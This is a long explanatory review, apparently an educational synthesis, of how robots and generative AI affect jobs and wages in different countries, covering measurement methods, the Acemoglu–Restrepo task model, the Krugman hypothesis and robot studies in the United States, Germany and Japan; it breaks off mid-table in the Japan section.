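# How technology's effects on jobs differ between countries, and how far US findings apply elsewhere

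## What is being compared, and how the effects are measured

Technologies that take over part of people's work affect employment and pay differently across countries. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) found that between 1990 and 2007 employment and wages did worse in the parts of the United States where industrial robots spread faster. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the same method to Germany, which had more robots per worker, and found no loss of total employment, because new service jobs made up for the manufacturing jobs lost.

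The same puzzle has returned with generative AI, meaning software such as ChatGPT that produces text, code or images on request. Findings differ between countries partly because the effects themselves differ, and partly because studies counted different things or compared different people, so the methods need explaining before the results.

### Outcomes that can move

Employment is a stock, the number of people in work at a given moment. Hiring adds to it, and separations (people who quit, retire or lose their jobs) subtract from it. Suppose a firm has 100 staff and 15 leave every year. If it hires 15 people, its staff stays at 100. If it hires only 5, it has 90 staff a year later, although it has dismissed nobody. The people affected are those the firm would otherwise have hired, many of whom are young. For this reason, Hernæs and Kostøl (2026) expect any effect of AI to appear among young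 workers before it appears in total employment, in their study of the Norwegian private sector, *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?*

National rules and habits affect which of these margins changes. Norwegian unions and employers negotiate pay sector by sector, which narrows wage differences, and employment protection (the laws and agreements that make dismissal slower or more costly) is strong. Employers there who need fewer people can more easily stop recruiting than cut pay or dismiss staff. A researcher who looked only at dismissals could therefore find no effect even as hiring fell. German manufacturing adjusted to robots in roughly this way. Existing workers stayed longer at their plants, often in new tasks, while young people who might have started in factories went into services instead.

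Changes in wages are harder to interpret than changes in headcount. If a firm stops hiring low-paid juniors, its average pay rises without anyone getting a raise. Results also depend on how pay is defined, since base pay leaves out bonuses and company shares.

Studies also count part-time work differently, which is easier to overlook. The US payroll study *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) covers only full-time workers, so someone who goes from full time to half time drops out of its count. Dauth and colleagues give part-timers a weight of one half, so the same change reduces their count by half a job. The Norwegian figures include every job with pay in the month, so their count stays the same.

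Unemployment can stay the same even when technology affects jobs, because it counts only people who have no job and are looking for one. A graduate who takes another degree, or works in a café, is not unemployed. In German regions with more predicted exposure to robots, young people moved away from vocational training and towards college. The robot studies therefore also include the employment-to-population ratio, the share of all residents who have work.

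### Exposure scores

Researchers usually identify the workers a technology might affect from descriptions of what each occupation does. An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that the technology could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them.

A widely used score for generative AI comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They started from O*NET, an American database that divides 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks, and had both human annotators and the language model GPT-4 label the work. The test is time. A task gets the label E1 if a person with a chatbot could do it in half the time or less, with no loss of quality. It gets E2 if the chatbot alone would not achieve that but additional software built on the model could. Everything else is E0. The occupation's score, which they call β, is

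β = E1 + 0.5 × E2,

where E1 and E2 stand for shares of the occupation's tasks. E2 counts for half because someone still has to build and install the software. Tasks that O*NET marks as core to the job weigh twice as much as supplementary ones.

Here is an invented office assistant with four tasks, whose labels follow examples in the rubric:

| Task | Label | Weight | Contribution to β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
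| Translate letters | E1 | 2 (core) | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Negotiate purchases | E2 | 2 (core) | 2 × 0.5 = 1 |
| Book restaurant tables | E2 | 1 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Clean and repair equipment | E0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 6 | 3.5 |

The score is 3.5 / 6, or about 0.58. The weight given to E2 matters a good deal, since counting only E1 would give 0.33 and counting E2 in full would give 0.83. In the Norwegian data, cleaners score 0.03, nurses 0.34, general office clerks 0.60 and one group of software developers 0.77.

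Most studies then rank occupations by score and divide the ranking into five groups (quintiles). The "most exposed fifth" in Norway is a fifth of occupations, however many people work in them. The number of workers in each group can therefore be very uneven. In the American payroll data, the top two quintiles contained about 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022.

The scores have known weaknesses. GPT-4 and the human annotators agreed on β only about 66% of the time, and the annotators knew language models better than they knew the occupations. The rubric also assumed a model that could take in about 2,000 words, far fewer than current systems can, so the scores are probably more useful now for ranking occupations than for judging how much of a job AI can do. Averaging them also treats tasks as independent. Hernæs and Kostøl cite Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, who argue that automating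 some tasks can free a worker to do the others better, and so may raise that worker's income.

Eloundou and colleagues didn't account for how long workers spend on each task, but this objection turns out to matter less. Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues recalculated β in *Across the Atlantic*, weighting each task by its share of the working day, and the new scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the unweighted ones.

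### Adoption is a different measurement

A high exposure score does not mean that anyone uses the technology, or that it replaces people where they do. Eloundou and colleagues deliberately did not distinguish between tools that help a worker and tools that displace one. In their review *AI and jobs* (2025), del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues stress that exposure scores also leave out the economic, legal and social factors that decide how likely adoption is and how fast it happens.

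The gap between what AI could do and what people use it for can be large. Fortune (2026) reported on a study by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory that compared AI's theoretical capabilities with work-related use of Anthropic's model Claude. AI could in theory cover most tasks in management, law, computing and office administration, but in most sectors actual use was a fraction of that.

Researchers measure AI adoption in several ways, all of them incomplete. Records of chatbot conversations are detailed, but they cover one company's customers. Surveys of firms cover the economy, but the European Union's survey counts a firm as an adopter if it uses any one of several AI technologies, however little. Surveys of workers measure use at work more directly. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked American workers about their ten most important tasks. They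 found that use varied widely between occupations and tasks, and that the rankings of occupations and tasks by use stayed stable from one survey wave to the next.

Adoption matters because a tool nobody uses should have little effect, but firms choose whether to adopt, and those that do may already differ from those that don't. An exposure score built from task descriptions avoids that problem but includes many workers whom the technology has not reached. Two countries with identical scores may therefore see different effects on jobs because firms in one of them adopted the tools sooner.

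### Comparing groups before and after

The basic method is difference-in-differences. Suppose a country has 200 young workers, half of them in exposed occupations, and we count them again a few years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposed occupations | 100 | 95 |
| Less exposed occupations | 100 | 105 |

The fall of 5 in the exposed group proves little, since interest rates and the end of the pandemic also affected hiring. The method uses the other group to estimate what would have happened anyway. That group grew by 5, so the estimated effect is −5 − 5 = −10. The exposed group has 95 workers instead of an estimated 105, a shortfall of about 9.5%.

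These comparisons assume that the two groups would have moved in parallel without AI. That may not hold in Norway, where the central bank raised interest rates from zero to 4.5% between September 2021 and January 2024, just as AI tools were spreading. If high rates hurt exposed occupations more than others, that harm would appear in the table as an effect of AI.

An event study is a partial check. It repeats the calculation for every month against the same base month and plots the results. A gap that hovers around zero until late 2022 and then runs −2, −5, −10 suggests that something changed at that point. A gap that was already falling before then suggests another cause. In the American payroll data, exposed and less exposed occupations drifted apart during the pandemic, but by November 2022 their relative position was roughly back where it had been. Since then, the gap between the most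 and least exposed fifths of occupations has grown to about 18 percentage points for workers aged 22 to 25. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as descriptive, not as estimates of what AI caused.

Many studies compare occupations inside the same firm in the same month, as Bagnoli and colleagues do. A bad year for the firm affects all the occupations being compared, so it cancels out. Any effect AI has on the firm as a whole also cancels out. If AI lets some companies expand and drives others out of business, a comparison within firms will miss the jobs gained and lost, while a national register will include them.

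### Instruments

The conditions that lead firms to buy robots can also affect employment. A factory with a full order book may buy robots and hire staff in the same year, and a simple comparison would wrongly attribute the new jobs to the robots. Researchers can get around this problem with an instrumental variable, or instrument, which is something that changes how much of the technology people adopt but has no other connection with the outcome.

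Acemoglu and Restrepo first predicted how exposed each commuting zone (an area within which people live and travel to work) was to robots. They multiplied each industry's share of local employment by that industry's national growth in robots per worker, then added the results. In Germany, carmaking gained more than 100 robots per thousand workers between 1994 and 2014. By the same method, a county with a tenth of its jobs in carmaking would have a predicted increase of more than 10 robots per thousand workers from that industry alone.

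"Robots and Jobs: Evidence from US Labor Markets" also uses data on robot adoption in the same industries in European countries that were ahead of the United States in using robots. Problems specific to American carmakers should not lead European carmakers to buy robots, so the part of American adoption that follows the European pattern is more likely to reflect progress in robotics. The paper uses that part to estimate the effect on jobs.

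The instrument still fails if a shock hits the same industry on both continents at once, as a surge of Chinese imports might. Acemoglu and Restrepo controlled for such trends, and also confirmed that the areas with most exposure after 1990 had not followed unusual trends between 1970 and 1990. Huang (2025), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the same idea to AI from 2010 to 2021, mostly before generative AI. Her instrument combined each industry's AI adoption in the EU with local employment patterns from 1990.

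### Relative and aggregate effects

Difference-in-differences gives a relative effect, the change in one group compared with another. An aggregate effect is the change across the whole economy. The first does not determine the second, as three imaginary countries show, each starting with 100 workers in each group:

| Country | Exposed, after | Less exposed, after | Gap | Total employment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
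| A | 90 | 100 | −10 | 190 (−5%) |
| B | 95 | 105 | −10 | 200 (no change) |
| C | 100 | 110 | −10 | 210 (+5%) |

The relative effect is the same in all three countries. Country A lost jobs. In country B, five people may just have moved from the exposed group to the other, and each move widens the gap twice because one group shrinks and the other grows. In country C, the exposed group lost no jobs and the other group grew. A gap of zero is also inconclusive, since AI could have raised or lowered employment in both groups together. Norway's gap was close to zero, with employment growing by 0.1% in the most exposed occupations and 0.3% in the least exposed from October 2022 to February 2026.

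The American payroll figures look most like country B. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 workers the exposed quintiles had at the start, they had 89 at the end, and they would have had 110 if they had kept pace with the others. This is the 19% shortfall that Brynjolfsson and colleagues give as their headline result. The exposed quintiles had 57% of the age group, so their losses lowered its total employment by about 6 percentage points, while growth in the other three raised it by about 4, for a net fall of 1.9%.

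Regional comparisons have the same limit. Robots in Michigan make cars cheaper in Texas too, and comparing regions misses a benefit they all share. To include it, economists need a model of how regions trade, so these national estimates rest on more assumptions than regional ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the employment-to-population ratio by 0.39 percentage points locally, but by only about 0.2 points nationally once their model includes such gains. Huang finds that employment fell in areas with more AI adoption, relative to other areas, but one more adopting firm per thousand changes the national ratio by anywhere from −0.20 to +0.15 points, depending on how much money AI saves.

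### Why so much of the evidence is American

Comparing young workers across hundreds of occupations requires very large samples, and the main US household survey is too small. The payroll company ADP handles pay for one in six American workers, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues follow 3.5 to 5 million of these workers each month, of whom less than a tenth are aged 22 to 25. Commercial firms also collect online job postings and résumés on a large scale, and O*NET lists the tasks in each occupation. Bagnoli and colleagues describe the evidence from outside the United States as comparatively thin, though it is growing quickly.

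The ADP sample is larger than Norway's register, but it has a higher share of large firms and exposed occupations than the US as a whole. Norway's register has about 3.1 million records a month, and every employer has to report to it.

Using the scores abroad means using American task descriptions too. Hernæs and Kostøl matched the scores to 397 Norwegian occupation codes, about 97% of the total. This works only if Norwegians in a given occupation, such as office clerks, do much the same tasks as Americans in it. Eloundou and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to countries with different industries, infrastructure, regulation or languages.

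## Why the same technology can have different effects in different countries

The same machine can raise employment at a firm in one country and lower it at a firm in another. The machine takes over work people did, which lowers demand for labour. It also makes the product cheaper, which can raise sales and create more work in the tasks people still do. Local wages, customers, and rules on hiring and dismissal affect which effect is larger.

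### The task model

Much of the research on automation uses a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In this model, making a product means completing a set of tasks, and either a person or a machine does each one. For a car, the tasks include welding the body, painting it, inspecting it and selling it. Automation adds to the tasks that machines can do, and firms use a machine for a task when it is cheaper than a worker.

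When machines take over tasks from people, workers receive a smaller share of the value the economy produces. This is the displacement effect. Lower costs also let firms cut prices and produce more, which raises the demand for labour in the remaining tasks. This is the productivity effect. Technology can also create new tasks that people do better than machines, such as programming robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this the reinstatement effect, and in their model it always raises the demand for labour.

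A simplified version of their decomposition fits in one line:

Δ ln(W × L) = Δ ln Y − D + N

W is the wage and L is employment, so W × L is the total wages employers pay. Y is the value of output, D is the displacement effect, and N is the reinstatement effect. Δ ln means, roughly, the percentage change. The full version adds terms for shifts between industries and for changes in the relative cost of labour and machines. The formula gives total pay, so it does not determine whether a fall in labour demand leads to fewer jobs or lower wages. That depends largely on a country's labour market.

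In this invented example, the same industry exists in three countries. In each country it sells 1,000 units a year, and each unit takes 10 hours of work to make. A new machine can do 4 of those hours and costs $30 per unit in all three countries. For simplicity, wages don't change and firms pass all their savings on to customers.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hourly wage | $30 | $10 | $30 |
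| Extra sales for each 1% off the price | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Price before | $300 | $100 | $300 |
| Price after | $210 | $90 | $210 |
| Units sold after | 1,900 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Hours of work before | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Hours of work after | 11,400 | 7,800 | 7,800 |
| Change in employment | +14% | −22% | −22% |

In a hypothetical example, the same machine removes four hours of work per unit in three countries. In country A, it replaces $120 of labour per unit for $30, so the price falls by 30% and sales nearly double. Customers in country B respond to prices in the same way, but the machine replaces only $40 of labour there, so the price barely falls and the extra sales can't make up for the lost hours. Country C saves as much per unit as country A, but its customers already have most of what they want, so the lower price raises sales by less.

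The formula gives the same answer. In country A, the value of output rises by 33% and labour's share of it falls from 100% to 86%. Multiplying 1.33 by 0.86 gives 1.14. In country B, the value of output rises by only 17% and labour's share falls to 67%.

Country B shows why Acemoglu and Restrepo worry about what they call "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough for firms to adopt but save little money. To avoid a net loss, country B would need 2,200 hours of new work elsewhere in its economy. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that the United States has had a similar shortfall of new work. They attribute its slower employment growth over three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement, and slower productivity growth.

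### Features of a country that change the result

In statistics, an effect modifier is something that changes the size or sign of an effect, as wages do in the example. Most of the possible modifiers affect both how much firms automate and what happens to jobs when they do, and the predictions for the two can differ.

| Feature of the country | How much firms automate | Jobs, where firms automate |
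| --- | --- | --- |
| High wages | More | Better, because savings are larger |
| Wage floors | More, in low-paid work | Worse, unless firms make low-paid workers more productive |
| Unions and works councils | Unclear | Better for existing staff, worse for newcomers |
| Strict employment protection | Unclear | Fewer dismissals and fewer hires |
| Older workforce | More | Better, because machines fill vacancies |
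| Exporting the goods or making the machines | More | Better |
| Skilled workforce | More | Better |
| Capacity to create new tasks | No direct effect | Better |

Wages alone can produce all three possible results. With country A's customers, no firm buys the machine at a wage below $7.50, and employment stays the same. Between $7.50 and about $17, firms buy it and employment falls. Above that, employment rises. A study of rich countries and a study of middle-income countries could therefore find opposite effects of wages without either being wrong.

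Wage floors, such as legal minimum wages, make it harder for displaced workers to find new jobs by accepting lower pay, so the usual prediction is larger job losses. Bičáková (2014), *The Trade-off Between Unemployment and Wage Inequality Revisited*, reports that in 2000 the minimum wage was 56% of the median wage in France and 36% in the United States. But a minimum wage also gives employers a reason to make low-paid workers productive enough to justify it. Puhani (2003), *A Test of the ‘Krugman Hypothesis’*, describes Acemoglu's suggestion that narrow pay differences may have led firms in continental Europe to choose different technologies from American firms, ones that helped less skilled workers more.

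Unions can protect jobs or reduce them, depending on what they bargain for. If they insist on higher pay, firms have more reason to automate and less to hire. *Should we be worried about robots taking our jobs?*, an article for Oxford University Press by the economists behind the German robot study, describes a different bargain, which helps explain why German factories kept their existing workers and hired fewer young ones. Firms retrained most of the workers whose tasks robots had taken over, and unions held back their wage demands in return. The economists did not observe any negotiations, but they suspect a deal between managers and works councils (elected bodies that represent a firm's staff) because retraining was more common in regions where more workers belonged to unions.

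Union membership is a poor guide to bargaining power in some countries. In Bičáková's figures for 2000, 10% of French workers and 13% of American workers belonged to a union, but collective agreements covered more than 90% of French workers and only 14% of Americans.

The effect of employment protection is the hardest to predict, because it can either slow automation or encourage it. Suppose a machine costs $35,000 a year and does the work of an employee who earns $40,000. If dismissal is free, the firm saves $5,000 a year by buying the machine. If strict protection raises the cost of dismissal to $25,000, the firm needs five years to recover it, and may delay automating until the employee leaves.

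Now suppose that the job is vacant and the machine costs $42,000 a year. A firm that can dismiss people freely will hire someone for $40,000. Where dismissal is expensive, the firm also has to allow for the possibility of ending the contract later. If that risk adds $3,000 a year, a new employee costs $43,000 and the firm buys the machine instead, so in this case strict employment protection encourages automation.

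So employment protection probably slows the automation of jobs that people already hold and speeds up the automation of vacant ones, which young people would otherwise have filled. As expected, job-posting studies outside the United States, covered in a later section, find larger falls in postings where protection is stricter. Katz (1998) had already described a similar divide in *Reflections on US Labour Market Performance*. He thought European institutions, especially employment protection laws, tended to keep married men in work while making it harder for new entrants to find steady jobs.

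Employment protection also affects when technology's effects appear. In *AI and the US labour market*, a study for the European Central Bank, Moder and Pommer (2026) expect AI's effects to appear in the United States earlier than in other major economies, partly because its labour market is relatively flexible and partly because many early adopters are there. A European study that finds no effect may therefore have been done too early.

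Age structure matters because automation does not displace workers when it fills jobs that firms cannot hire for. Benmelech and Zator (2023), in *Robots and Firm Investment*, found that German firms invested more in automation when they had trouble finding suitable workers, and that firms which bought robots went on to employ more people. Wage agreements stop German pay from rising freely when workers are scarce, so scarcity often leads to unfilled vacancies, and wage data alone would understate the cost of labour to these firms. An ageing country is likely to have more such shortages, so automation may displace fewer workers there, but older workers who do lose their jobs may find it harder to change occupation.

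How much of a technology a country adopts depends on its industries. In the data that Benmelech and Zator used, carmakers installed about 6.1 new robots per thousand workers in a typical year, compared with 0.24 in the whole economy. The effect on jobs also depends on exports. A carmaker that sells abroad can win customers from foreign rivals by cutting its price, so its sales respond more strongly to a price cut, as in country A. Some of the jobs it gains are jobs that other countries lose, and its advantage shrinks if its rivals buy the same robots. Countries that make the machines also gain work when other countries automate. Most robot manufacturers are in Japan, Switzerland or Germany.

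Something similar may be true of AI, since many of the companies that build it are American. Moder and Pommer point out that their estimates don't explicitly capture jobs created by investment in developing and deploying AI.

Skilled workers can usually move more easily to tasks that machines don't do, so a skilled workforce is predicted to make technology's effect on jobs more positive. Puhani found tentative evidence that Germans with an apprenticeship certificate avoided the fall in relative demand that hurt American high-school graduates. But a skilled workforce may also adopt new technology faster. The prediction about jobs is based mostly on machines and computers that replaced routine work, and it may not hold for generative AI, which can do many of the tasks of educated workers.

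The direction of the effect on jobs is clearest for a country's capacity to create new tasks, but this capacity is probably the hardest factor to measure in advance. It depends on things like new firms, research and training. The American slowdown in creating new tasks that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe suggests that a country can lose some of this capacity over time.

### The Krugman hypothesis

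In the 1990s many economists thought a single shock was raising inequality in the United States and unemployment in Europe because the two had different institutions. Krugman's *Technology's Revenge* (1994) was an influential account of this view. Over the previous two decades, the real wages of young American men without college degrees had fallen by 20% or more. Wage gaps had grown less in Western Europe, but its unemployment rate had risen from under 3% in 1973 to more than 11%, compared with 6% in the United States.

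Paul Krugman, an American economist, argued that technology had reduced demand for less skilled workers in both the United States and Europe, but with different effects. American unemployment benefits were low and lasted 26 weeks, and people without work often had no health insurance, so they took whatever jobs they could get and wages fell. European benefits let people turn down badly paid jobs, and regulations made employers less willing to offer them, so unemployment rose.

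He had reasons to blame technology rather than trade with poorer countries. In 1979 a young American man with a college degree and five years' experience earned 30% more than a similar man with a high-school degree. By 1989 he earned 74% more. Firms would normally respond to such a rise in graduates' relative pay by hiring fewer of them, but they raised the average skill of their workforces instead, which suggests that they needed skilled people more than before. The shift also took place within industries, including those that face little foreign competition.

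Europe also had generous welfare states in the 1960s, yet its unemployment was lower than America's. Krugman (1994), in *Europa sin trabajo, América sin un céntimo*, the Spanish edition of an article on jobs and wages, suggested that markets were already making incomes more equal before 1970, so a minimum wage or a generous benefit did little harm. Once demand shifted away from low-paid workers, he argued, the same rules began to keep some of them out of work. On this view, an institution can be harmless for decades and start to matter only after a particular shock, so estimates of its effect from before the shock would be misleading.

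### How Card, Kramarz and Lemieux tested it

Card, Kramarz and Lemieux (1996), in *Changes in the Relative Structure of Wages and Employment*, tested the idea on the United States, Canada and France in the 1980s. France had the most rigid wages and the United States the most flexible. They grouped people by age and education and compared how each group's wages and employment rates changed in each country.

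They also needed a measure of how hard the shock had hit each group, since nobody observes a fall in demand directly. Puhani explains that they used either the group's wage at the start of the period or how many of its members used computers, assuming that demand had fallen most for low-paid groups and groups that used computers less.

If Krugman was right, the less skilled should have lost most in pay in the United States and most in jobs in France.

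| Change for less skilled workers, relative to others | United States | Canada | France |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wages, predicted | Largest fall | Smaller fall | Little or no fall |
| Wages, found | Largest fall | Somewhat smaller fall | No fall |
| Employment, predicted | Smallest fall | Larger fall | Largest fall |
| Employment, found | Little sign of the predicted differences | Little sign | Little sign |

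French institutions protected the pay of less skilled workers, as predicted. But in the 1999 version of their study, Card and colleagues found little evidence for the prediction that this protection would reduce these workers' employment relative to similar workers in North America.

Part of the explanation may be that Europe's problem was broader than a shortage of jobs for the unskilled. Jackman, Layard and colleagues, in *European versus US unemployment*, pointed out that a shift in demand towards skill should have lowered unemployment among skilled Europeans, but it rose. That looks more like the result of a general slump in demand, or a problem affecting the whole labour market, than of a technology that favoured skilled workers.

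Puhani objects that the starting wage used in the test may be a poor measure of a shock, and that the test ignores changes in the supply of skills. Supply mattered in Britain, where universities and colleges produced so many more skilled workers in the 1990s that the pay gap between more and less educated workers stayed fairly constant, even though technology was shifting demand in the same direction as in America. The stable pay gap was therefore not a sign of rigid wages. The test also runs into difficulty if firms choose their technology to suit local wages, as Acemoglu suggests, because France and the United States would then never have had the same shock.

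Later tests gave Krugman more support. Puhani compared the United States, Britain and western Germany in the 1990s, when unemployment in Germany rose relative to the other two countries. He found that wages for less skilled Germans had been too rigid, which raised the relative risk of unemployment for young people and the least educated. Britain did not fit Krugman's explanation as well, because its less skilled workers also became more likely to be out of work, despite flexible pay.

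Bičáková then compared France with the United States and Britain from 1990 to 2002, estimating how much of a change in the market wage reaches workers' pay. Her baseline figures were 84% in both Britain and the United States and 80% in France. The gap was wider at the bottom of the pay scale, at 96% in Britain, 83% in the United States and 74% in France. She concluded that Krugman's account does explain the French experience in that period. Her method differed from that of Card and colleagues, so it's hard to tell whether the 1990s were different or her approach picked up something theirs had missed.

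Unemployment figures can also understate job losses where wages are flexible, because some people stop looking for work when pay falls far enough. Katz found that in 1996 American men aged 25 to 54 had an unemployment rate of 4.3%, against 5.5% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But the share of these men without work, including those not looking, was slightly higher in the United States, at 12.1% against 11.9%. Bičáková therefore extends the hypothesis to say that a fall in demand raises unemployment where wages are rigid, but raises both inequality and the number of people who have left the labour force where wages are flexible. Part of America's apparent success in keeping people in work in Krugman's comparison therefore came from not counting people who weren't looking for work.

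The failed prediction matters when applying findings about technology from one country to another. Rigid wages in France were easy to observe and affected pay as economists expected, but their effect on jobs differed from the prediction because it also depended on the supply of skills, the wider economy and which technologies firms had chosen. Several countries with rigid wages did well in the same period. Katz notes that unskilled workers in Norway and Germany tended to have lower unemployment than those in Britain and Canada, where pay was more flexible.

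Early American data on AI do not follow Krugman's pattern either. In the 1980s, the flexible American market absorbed the shock mainly through pay. Moder and Pommer compared occupations where AI is likely to replace people with those where it is not. Between 2019 and 2025, employment grew by about 15 percentage points less in the high-risk occupations, but growth in median hourly pay did not differ significantly. The comparison starts three years before ChatGPT and covers the pandemic, so AI may not explain the whole gap in employment, and pay may still adjust later.

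## Robots and other automation studied one country at a time

Card, Kramarz and Lemieux had to infer how much technology had affected each group of workers because nobody had measured the technology itself, but economists who study industrial robots can count the machines. The International Federation of Robotics surveys robot suppliers every year and publishes the number of robots by industry and country. It counts only machines that work automatically and can be reprogrammed for different tasks, such as welding or packing, which excludes looms and lifts. Most single-country studies of robots use these figures. The studies cover the period from 1978 to 2017, before generative AI, and their authors have since revised several of the best-known results.

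### The American estimate

Acemoglu and Restrepo divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones. Written out in full, their measure of each zone's exposure to robots is:

exposure of a zone = sum over all industries of (industry's share of local jobs × APR)

APR = rise in robots per thousand workers − (growth in output × robots per thousand workers at the start)

APR stands for "adjusted penetration of robots". The subtraction removes the robots an industry adds just to produce more, which grow roughly in proportion to output and take over no new tasks. If an industry goes from 10 robots per thousand workers to 25 while its output grows by 20%, its APR is 15 − 0.2 × 10 = 13. A zone with a tenth of its jobs in that industry, and no other industries that use robots, has an exposure of 1.3. The correction made little difference in practice, because most industries had few robots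 in 1993.

For the instrument, they used the same formula with average figures for Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden. They left out Germany because it was so far ahead that its pattern might have little relevance to the American one. They also used each zone's industry mix from 1970, so that early robots could not have influenced it. American robot figures by industry begin only in 2004, so they had to scale up three years of growth to represent fourteen, which is a weakness in the data.

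Exposure to robots varied widely. Pittsburgh's was about one robot per thousand workers higher than Omaha's, and Detroit's was about nine higher than that of West Palm Beach, Florida. One more robot per thousand workers lowered hourly wages by 0.77% and the local employment-to-population ratio by 0.39 percentage points. One robot per thousand workers is about 0.6 robots per thousand residents, so 3.9 fewer employed residents per thousand means a little over six local jobs lost per robot.

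The loss of six jobs per robot is larger than direct replacement can explain under the paper's assumption that one robot replaces about three workers in the tasks it takes over. The rest of the loss came from lower local spending. Construction, shops and personal services also lost jobs in exposed zones, and house prices and rents fell. In one version of the estimate, manufacturing accounted for only 0.16 points of a 0.45-point fall in employment. About three-quarters of the people who lost work stopped looking for it, so unemployment figures would have included only about a quarter of them.

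Robots had a different effect from other equipment. Zones whose industries invested more in computers or in machinery as a whole did no worse than others, and some estimates suggest they did better. Chinese imports are estimated to have reduced the employment ratio by about 1 point over the same period, roughly two and a half times as much as robots did.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's later national estimates for the United States, 0.2 points for employment and 0.42% for wages, fall within the ranges in their 2017 working paper, 0.18 to 0.34 points and 0.25% to 0.5%. The size of the effect also depends on the period studied. Their headline local estimates end in 2007 to exclude the financial crisis. Extending the period to 2014 shrank the effect on employment from −0.39 to −0.25 points and increased the effect on wages from −0.77% to −1.13%. They suggest that wages kept falling in the affected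 zones and that this brought back some of the jobs. Flexible American pay may therefore have absorbed part of the shock, as Krugman would have expected, but the adjustment took longer than the period the original estimates covered.

### Germany

Germany is the closest thing to a repeat of the American study in another country. Dauth and colleagues applied the shared method to 402 counties between 1994 and 2014, with an instrument built from robot adoption in seven other European countries. The average German county gained 4.6 robots per thousand workers. If each had done as much harm as in the United States, the employment-to-population ratio would have fallen by about 1.8 points. The authors found a change close to zero, made up of two larger ones:

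| Effect of one more robot per thousand workers | Change in employment | Jobs per robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturing | −0.47% | −1.7 |
| Other sectors | +0.72% | +2.0 |
| Total | +0.07% | +0.3 |

The estimated total effect is more certain than the separate effects on manufacturing and other sectors. Counties with similar industries tend to have good and bad years together, and after adjusting for this, neither the loss in manufacturing nor the gain elsewhere is statistically significant at the 5% level. The margin of error for the total runs from about −0.3% to +0.4%. On a comparable measure, the American estimate is a loss of about 1.7%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two countries.

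The new service jobs were mostly in firms that sell to other businesses, such as IT, cleaning and security companies. Restaurants and hairdressers gained almost nothing. In the United States, by contrast, the loss of factory wages hurt local services. Outsourcing may explain some of the new jobs. If a carmaker hands its cleaning to a contractor, the statistics show one manufacturing job lost and one service job gained, though the same person may be doing the same work. The study suggests that robots may have sped up such changes, but it did not measure by how much.

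In Germany, robots displaced factory workers at a similar rate in every industry, but the offsetting service jobs came almost entirely from robots in car plants. The study links this to exports, since a firm with a large market can expand more when its costs fall. Another country with as many robots but no comparable car industry might lose factory jobs as Germany did without gaining the service jobs.

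More than half of the shortfall in manufacturing jobs came from people who entered the labour market after 1994 and would otherwise have gone into factories. Robots also made existing workers more likely to stay at their original plant, and this effect was about twice as large in regions where union membership was above the median. The loss of manufacturing jobs in those regions was about a third as large as elsewhere. According to the paper, these regions may differ from others in ways besides union membership, and the margins of error are wide.

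The German findings on pay have changed since the first version of the study, *German Robots*. In it, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2017) estimated that each robot eliminated two manufacturing jobs, or about 275,000 in total, which was 23% of the decline in German manufacturing employment over the period. They also found that workers in exposed industries kept their jobs in exchange for lower wages, which fitted the bargain they suspected between managers and works councils.

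In the 2021 version, a worker in a highly exposed industry earned less in total over the twenty years than a similar worker in an industry with little exposure. The gap was about 9% of one year's pay and was not statistically significant. Workers who stayed with their employer earned more, often after moving to better jobs in the same plant, while those who had to leave earned less and did not easily recover. Machine operators lost the most, about 41% of a year's pay by the same comparison. The older summary, that German workers accepted lower pay in exchange for job security, now fits some workers but not the group as a whole.

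### Japan

Japanese firms adopted robots long before their competitors abroad, so other countries' adoption could not serve as an instrument for Japan's. *Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2022) uses robot prices instead, calculated from Japan Robot Association records of the number and value of robots shipped for each kind of work between 1978 and 2017. Welding robots became much cheaper, while the price of assembly robots changed little. Carmakers buy many welding robots and electronics firms buy mostly assembly robots, so the two industries faced different price changes for reasons that had little to do with their own demand for workers.

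The authors gave each industry its own robot price, a weighted average in logarithms:

ln(price for the industry) = sum over kinds of robot of (share of the industry's initial robot spending × ln(price of that kind))

If welding robots become 50% cheaper and assembly robots 10% cheaper, the average robot price falls by 42% for an industry that spent 80% of its robot budget on welding and 20% on assembly, and by 18% for one with the opposite split. The study tests whether employment grew more in the first industry.

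A 1% fall in the price of robots raised the number of robots by 1.54% and employment by 0.44%. Production also rose, and product prices fell in estimates that left out electrical machinery, whose price data are unreliable. This is the productivity effect. The evidence comes from only 13 industries observed at 8 dates, but the result held in estimates using export prices for robots, which domestic demand should affect less.

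They then moved to commuting zones, to compare Japan with the United States. One more robot per thousand workers raised employment in a Japanese zone by about 1.9%. Taken alone, this makes Japan look like the opposite of America, but other results from the same regressions narrow the gap:

| Effect of one more robot per thousand workers in a Japanese zone | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Employment | +1.9% |
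| Population | +1.8% |
| Employment-to-population ratio | +0.1 points, not distinguishable from zero |
| Hours per worker | −1.9% |
| Hourly pay | +4.0% |

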